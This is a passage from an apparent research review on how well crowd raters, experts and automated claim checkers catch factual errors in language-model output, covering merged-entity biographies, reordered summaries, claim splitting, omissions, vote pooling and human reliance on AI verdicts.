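### Overgeneralisation and lost qualifiers

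An overgeneralised statement usually starts from a real finding. The writer may drop a condition, apply a result to people the study did not include, or present one small study as settled knowledge. A large relative gain can also mislead when the starting point is close to zero. If a system finds 0.2% of the relevant documents, a 50% improvement raises that to only 0.3%.

Specialists are better at judging such statements because they know what else the field has found. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. The specialist who checked it found recent reviews that praised the method, but few direct comparisons with other methods, and marked the claim inconclusive. A crowd rater or a research agent could easily have found the same praise and taken it as support.

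Errors in medical answers are often about how certain or how common something is. Cecil and Freedman's guide for annotators gives the example "Normal body temperature is always 98.6F", where only the word "always" is wrong. In another example, a parent asks for the most common causes of a rash with fever, and the answer includes Kawasaki disease, which is rare. A checker that reduced this answer to the claim that Kawasaki disease can cause a rash with fever would find ample support for the claim and miss the error.

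### When every claim is true and the paragraph is false

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. Llama 2 merged two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. Its answer, shortened, would be: "Dick Hanley was a swimmer. He was born in 1936 and died in 1970."

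| Claim | Page on the swimmer | Page on the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was a swimmer | supports it | does not support it |
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936 | supports it | does not support it |
| Dick Hanley died in 1970 | does not support it | supports it |

FActScore counts a claim as supported if any page in its source supports it. Each of the three claims about Dick Hanley has such a page, so the answer scores 100%, even though no one named Dick Hanley fits all three.

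Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It finds the page that best matches the group and checks every claim against that page alone. The swimmer's page supports two of the three claims, so the score falls to 67%. In a real biography that mixed facts about three men called John Hemming, the score fell from 100% to 71%.

When people scored biographies by two open models, correcting for mix-ups between people with the same name lowered the scores by 8% to 16%. Chiang and Lee chose names shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. The models are also old, and even then ChatGPT mixed people up less often.

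Crowd raters would be unlikely to catch such a mixture unaided, because nothing in the text suggests that it describes two men, and the dates are plausible for one. A rater who searched for the name might find both men's pages, and an expert on either man would notice at once, but the study did not test either group.

True statements can also give a false account of what caused what. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

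The researchers measured how well checkers distinguished the true summaries from the reordered ones, using the AUC statistic described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. FActScore, which used GPT-4o mini in this test, scored 0.50. The same model scored 0.64 when it read the whole summary without splitting it. Even when 80% to 90% of the pairs of events were in the wrong order, FActScore scored 0.51, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary.

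Splitting the text therefore removed the evidence the model needed. A better splitting method can recover some of it. Zheng and colleagues' checker, which also verifies the order of events, beat the existing claim-splitting methods by more than 8%. Real chatbot answers rarely have their events shuffled on purpose, so the test shows that this weakness exists but not how often it matters.

*SoK* argues that a claim can follow from true premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than the words state. A splitting method that kept every statement true could still lose what the text implied.

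### Ambiguous references and bad splits

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows how omitting a detail when extracting a claim can change the verdict. Suppose a sentence reports that John Smith argued for government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the checker extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", it may find that he opposes regulation of AI and wrongly reject the sentence.

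A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, if "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", the checker might accept the claim because it found a John Miller who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own system, Claimify, extracts claims only when it can interpret a sentence with high confidence. If it can't resolve an ambiguity from the context, it skips the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It skipped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model. The rule avoids false alarms but leaves any errors in those sentences unchecked.

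*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares how two checkers split a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, into claims. FActScore produced vague claims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", with no mention of what it was a factor in. VeriScore produced clearer claims but left out the sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on. There is also no agreed size for a claim. In a comparison cited in *Molecular Facts* (2024), one method extracted an average of 20 claims per biography and another extracted 33.

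Hu and colleagues then measured whether splitting improved the final verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts a system accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. A verifier is the model that compares claims with evidence.

| Text and verifier | No splitting | FActScore's splitting | VeriScore's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
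| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

The researchers conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones, which can check a complex sentence without splitting it. One exception is that VeriScore's method slightly improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ChatGPT answers. Bad splits seem to have caused the largest loss on those answers. When a model reviewed FActScore's claims for splitting errors and rewrote them, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

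Splitting a claim can also make verification worse. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found this when it broke numerical claims into yes-or-no questions, mainly because some of the questions were about side issues.

The argument for splitting statements into smaller claims is that a checker can miss one false detail among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can accept a three-part claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighs a contradiction in the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same mistake by a system that did not split a complex statement. DeepFact-Eval, which gives one verdict per sentence, accepted a sentence that correctly listed the datasets used to test a research agent but wrongly described one of them as requiring multi-step reasoning.

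Whether splitting a claim into smaller ones helps depends partly on the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on a dataset where each smaller claim had its own matching evidence. On the same dataset, splitting made almost no difference when the smaller claims were checked against the original claim's evidence. On another dataset, where the smaller claims had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

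### Omissions

A checker that extracts claims from an answer can't detect what the answer leaves out. FActScore, for example, would give a perfect score to an answer with one true sentence, even if the answer omitted other information a patient needed.

Experts are better able to notice missing information. In the radiology reports that Zhou and colleagues studied, radiologists found most of the omissions, while nonphysicians found only a fifth. In Cecil and Freedman's study, missing information also made up a larger share of the medical professionals' comments than of any other group's. However, the professionals made only about 37 such comments, compared with about 100 from the judge.

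Reviewers don't always agree that an omission is an error. Cecil and Freedman did not ask annotators to count missing information as an error. In one case, a parent asked whether a child with worsening lung function needed higher doses of medicine, and the answer was to see a doctor immediately. An annotator objected that the answer did not mention antibiotics or ventilation. The general practitioner thought this information would help but agreed with the fact-checker that nothing in the answer was inaccurate.

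General practitioners found an error in about 88% of the sections with a comment about missing information, and fact-checkers found one in about 58%. Doctors may be better at recognizing when missing information makes advice misleading, but the wording of their questionnaire also encouraged them to accept the comments. A developer who wants raters to report omissions would need to ask for them separately.

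### Detection by kind of error

The table lists the results that isolate one kind of error. The figures for omissions and wrong locations are from Zhou and colleagues' radiology reports, and the one for minor fabrications is from Nahar, Seo and colleagues. Empty cells mark combinations these studies did not measure.

| Kind of error | Crowd raters and other laypeople | Experts | Claim checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
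| Wrong names, numbers and details | Caught 25% of minor fabrications and 48% of wrong locations | Caught 88% to 93% of wrong locations | VeriFin caught all 600 false financial claims |
| Invented or misattributed citations | | | |
| Overgeneralisation and lost qualifiers | | | |
| Reversed order or cause | | | FActScore did no better than chance |
| True facts about different people | | | FActScore's ratings were 8% to 16% too high |
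| Ambiguous references | | | Claimify left 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences unchecked |
| Omissions | Caught 20% | Caught 72% to 75% | |

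## Does combining raters, or people and machines, catch more?

Combining several people's verdicts can raise or lower the share of errors they catch, depending on the rule used. Three raters who each notice a fifth of the errors could together notice about half, but a majority vote among them would miss nearly nine in ten. In some experiments, combining people with automated checkers has worked better than using either alone. Crowd raters helped raise accuracy on Gemini's sentences from 87.7% to as much as 91.3%, and specialists' accuracy on test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% when they reviewed AI checkers' evidence.

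### Pooling flags and voting on them

A first-pass annotator in Cecil and Freedman's medical study caught about 21% of the faulty sections. If three raters each had a 21% chance of noticing an error, independently of one another, at least one would notice it 51% of the time (1 − 0.79³). A majority, meaning at least two of them, would notice it 11% of the time (3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³).

| Chance that each rater notices the error | At least one of three | Majority of three | At least one of five | Majority of five |
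|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 51% | 11% | 69% | 7% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | over 99% | 84% |

Adding raters to a majority vote makes it more likely to catch an error that each rater would probably notice, but less likely to catch one that each would probably miss. A developer who pays for five opinions instead of three and takes the majority will therefore catch fewer errors of the second kind.

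Pooling keeps every flag that any rater raises, so it also collects everyone's false alarms. The results below assume 100 sections, of which 30 are faulty (close to the share in the medical study), raters whose flags are right 87% of the time, and false alarms that are also independent.

| Rule | Errors found (of 30) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 6.3 | 0.9 | 87% |
| Any of three raters | 15.2 | 2.8 | 85% |
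| Majority of three raters | 3.4 | 0.04 | 99% |

Pooling the raters' flags triples the false alarms here but barely lowers precision, because these raters seldom flag a correct section. Pooling would be less attractive in a text with few errors. If only 3 sections in 100 were faulty, more than two thirds of the pooled flags would be false alarms, and someone would have to review every flag.

The same arithmetic applies to a person and a machine. In the medical study, fresh runs of the GPT-5 judge caught 67% of the faulty sections. If the judge's misses were independent of an annotator's, the two together would catch 1 − 0.33 × 0.79, or 74%. That is only seven points more than the judge alone, but more than three times the annotator's 21%.

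### Shared blind spots

These figures assume that each rater has the same chance of noticing every error. In practice, some errors are harder to notice, and raters tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each rater catches 40% of the easier half of the errors and 2% of the harder half. The average is still 21%, but three raters together would catch 42% instead of 51%. Ten would catch 59% instead of 91%, because they would find nearly all the easy errors but few of the hard ones.

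The medical annotators seem to have overlapped less than that in the errors they noticed. By the earlier estimate, when one annotator had noticed a real error, a second had a 24% to 31% chance of noticing it too, not much above the overall rate of 21%. Two annotators together would therefore catch about 35% to 37% of the errors, compared with 38% if they were independent.

Pooling the annotators' flags would still have missed many faulty sections. General practitioners judged 692 of the reviewed sections faulty, but annotators had flagged at most 410 of the reviewed sections, so at least 282 faulty sections (41%) had no flag from any annotator who read them. The true share was probably higher, because this count mostly excludes errors that the GPT-5 judge also missed.

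### Majority votes on single sentences

Voting looks much better in the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, where taking the majority of five or six crowd verdicts per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% accuracy for the majority vote in the same wave, so the gain may have been closer to ten points than five.

Even so, the majority vote was right less often than the 90% expected if five raters judged independently, each with a 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence. This suggests that mistakes were concentrated on certain sentences, where more votes would not have helped.

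The rise in accuracy also doesn't establish that voting caught more errors. If 20% of the sentences are false, and each rater accepts 85% of the true ones and catches 35% of the false ones, each rater's accuracy is 75%. A majority vote of five such raters, judging independently, would catch only 24% of the false sentences, but it would accept 97% of the true ones, so accuracy would still rise to 83%. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened in the DeepMind study.

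### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues accepted their checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% with the checker alone to 89.3%, and required human verdicts on only 15% of the sentences.

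The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. However, a range of other cut-offs also did better than the checker on its own.

Routing by confidence cannot correct mistakes that a checker makes confidently. About 125 of the checker's 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence cut-off, so the crowd's verdicts on them were never used.

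Routing questions between people and a model also requires a confidence score that tends to be lower when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini with more than 420 crowd raters on questions that ranged from looking up facts to detecting deception. Routing by confidence produced 69.3% correct answers, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the crowd right on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have gained almost nine percentage points. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to identify those questions.

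In most of these tasks, people answered questions rather than looking for errors in answers, so the result may not apply to fact-checking. But it does suggest that the DeepMind gain depended on an unusually informative confidence score.

### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups who each saw a different selection of the checker's output. Each group had about 72 people, with no overlap between groups. Raters who saw any output also saw a warning that it could be misleading.

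| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

A caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the separate scores for sentences the checker got right and wrong are consistent with 67.3%. The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other two numbers in that row and is not a published figure.

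The quotes helped raters when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters relied on it too much and did much worse than people with no help. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce this effect.

Search results without selected quotes made little difference (68.7%). Raters who saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from the score of raters who had no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. None of the nine forms of help saved time.

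Whether to show raters a checker's verdicts depends on how often the verdicts are right. If raters responded the same way to a more accurate checker, showing them its reasoning and verdicts would beat showing quotes alone once it was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the checker would do better without the raters. By these rough figures, showing crowd raters a full verdict is the best choice only in the narrow range between those two accuracy levels.

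In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group saw the full article, another its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third a language model's explanation. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the full article, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast but detected fewer errors. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones.

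In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Many used the passages to recognize when a persuasive explanation was misleading. Explanations may therefore be less harmful when people read the evidence behind them.

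### The best result, and what practice did to it

To get enough verdicts for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the condition with search results and quotes and opened it to all previous participants. Individual raters now scored 75.1% on the 280 difficult sentences, and their majority verdict scored 84.5%. Combining these majority verdicts with the checker's own verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3%, the best result in the study.

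Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice rather than the quotes. The 89.3% came from the first wave, when raters were new to the task, while many of those who produced the 91.3% had practised. In the last wave, practised raters scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences without help, almost as much as the earlier group had scored with quotes.

That last wave compared practised raters directly. Sending the difficult sentences to unassisted people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and giving those people quotes raised it only to 90.5%. The fullest help, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that is useful to beginners can evidently make practised raters less accurate, so a developer who tests an assistant on new raters would need to test it again once they have practice.

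### Specialists judging a checker's evidence

Huang and colleagues combined people and machines in a different order. Their PhD-level specialists first judged the hidden test claims without help and got 60.8% right. An AI checker then judged the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the existing label, a specialist compared the reasons for each and changed the label only if the checker had the stronger evidence. The researchers repeated this with two more checkers, each stronger than the last. They told the specialists that both human and AI verdicts contained mistakes, but did not say how accurate the checkers were.

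| Round | Checker | Accuracy of the specialists' labels | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | None | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues report that specialists corrected their labels on 22.4% of the test claims after seeing a correct AI verdict, and that a wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%. The difference between these shares exactly matches the rise in accuracy from 60.8% to 80.4%, so the shares are from the first audit. Specialists were initially wrong and the checker right on 40 claims, and they corrected 32 of these. They were initially right and the checker wrong on 23, and they adopted its wrong verdict on four. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and all of those labels stayed wrong.

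The specialists' 80.4% was better than the first checker's own score of about 73%, so they did more than copy its verdicts.

Nearly two thirds of the 30-point gain came in that first audit, with the weakest checker. Stronger checkers can account for at most the other 10.5 points, and probably less, because the specialists were also seeing the same claims for a third and fourth time. No comparison group reread the claims without an AI's evidence, so part of the first gain could also have come from rereading.

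The test claims may have exaggerated the improvement, because 84% of them were planted errors and anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their score. Until the second audit, their labels scored no better than rejecting every claim would have.

The process may not have needed human judgement. When Huang and colleagues had the AI checkers audit one another, the labels were more accurate than the audited checker's own verdicts. A weaker checker auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. This is consistent with the 16 claims that stayed wrong because neither side had found the right evidence.

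### Why specialists gained more than crowd raters

The two studies' results look more alike when split by whether the AI was right. Without that split, they seem to support different conclusions about whether to show people an AI's verdict and reasons.

| People who saw a verdict with reasons | AI right: accuracy without and with it | AI wrong: accuracy without and with it | How often the AI was right |
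|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters, 280 difficult sentences | 71% → 86% | 62% → about 45% | 60.5% |
| Specialists, first audit | 62% → 92% | 59% → 49% | 73% |

The specialists also did worse where the AI was wrong. Their loss was smaller, but it was only four claims, too few to show that they resist bad advice better than crowd raters do. The clearer difference is that the specialists made much better use of good advice. They accepted 80% of the corrections they needed, while the crowd raters' wrong verdicts fell by only about half.

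The AI's accuracy also explains some of the gap. Jain and colleagues chose sentences on which their checker was unsure. If the checker had been right 73% of the time and the crowd raters had responded in the same way, its verdicts and reasons would have raised their accuracy by about six points instead of two or three, still well short of the specialists' gain of almost 20.

The order probably mattered too. The specialists gave their verdict before they saw the AI's, while the crowd raters saw the checker's output above the sentence from the start. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that asking people to decide first can reduce over-reliance. The specialists also had a rule that put the burden of proof on the AI, and they had more time. They spent very roughly 8 to 14 minutes per claim in the first audit, compared with about four minutes per sentence for the crowd raters.

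Subject knowledge may have helped the specialists recognise sound evidence, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The general practitioners in Cecil and Freedman's study also gave a verdict before responding to other reviewers' comments, but then had to answer a question on the assumption that the comments were correct. They changed more than a third of their initial "no error" verdicts. Many of those changes may have been right, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but wrong comment could also sway an adjudicator. A study could measure how much of the difference comes from expertise by giving crowd raters the specialists' procedure, in which they record their own verdict first and follow a rule for changing it.
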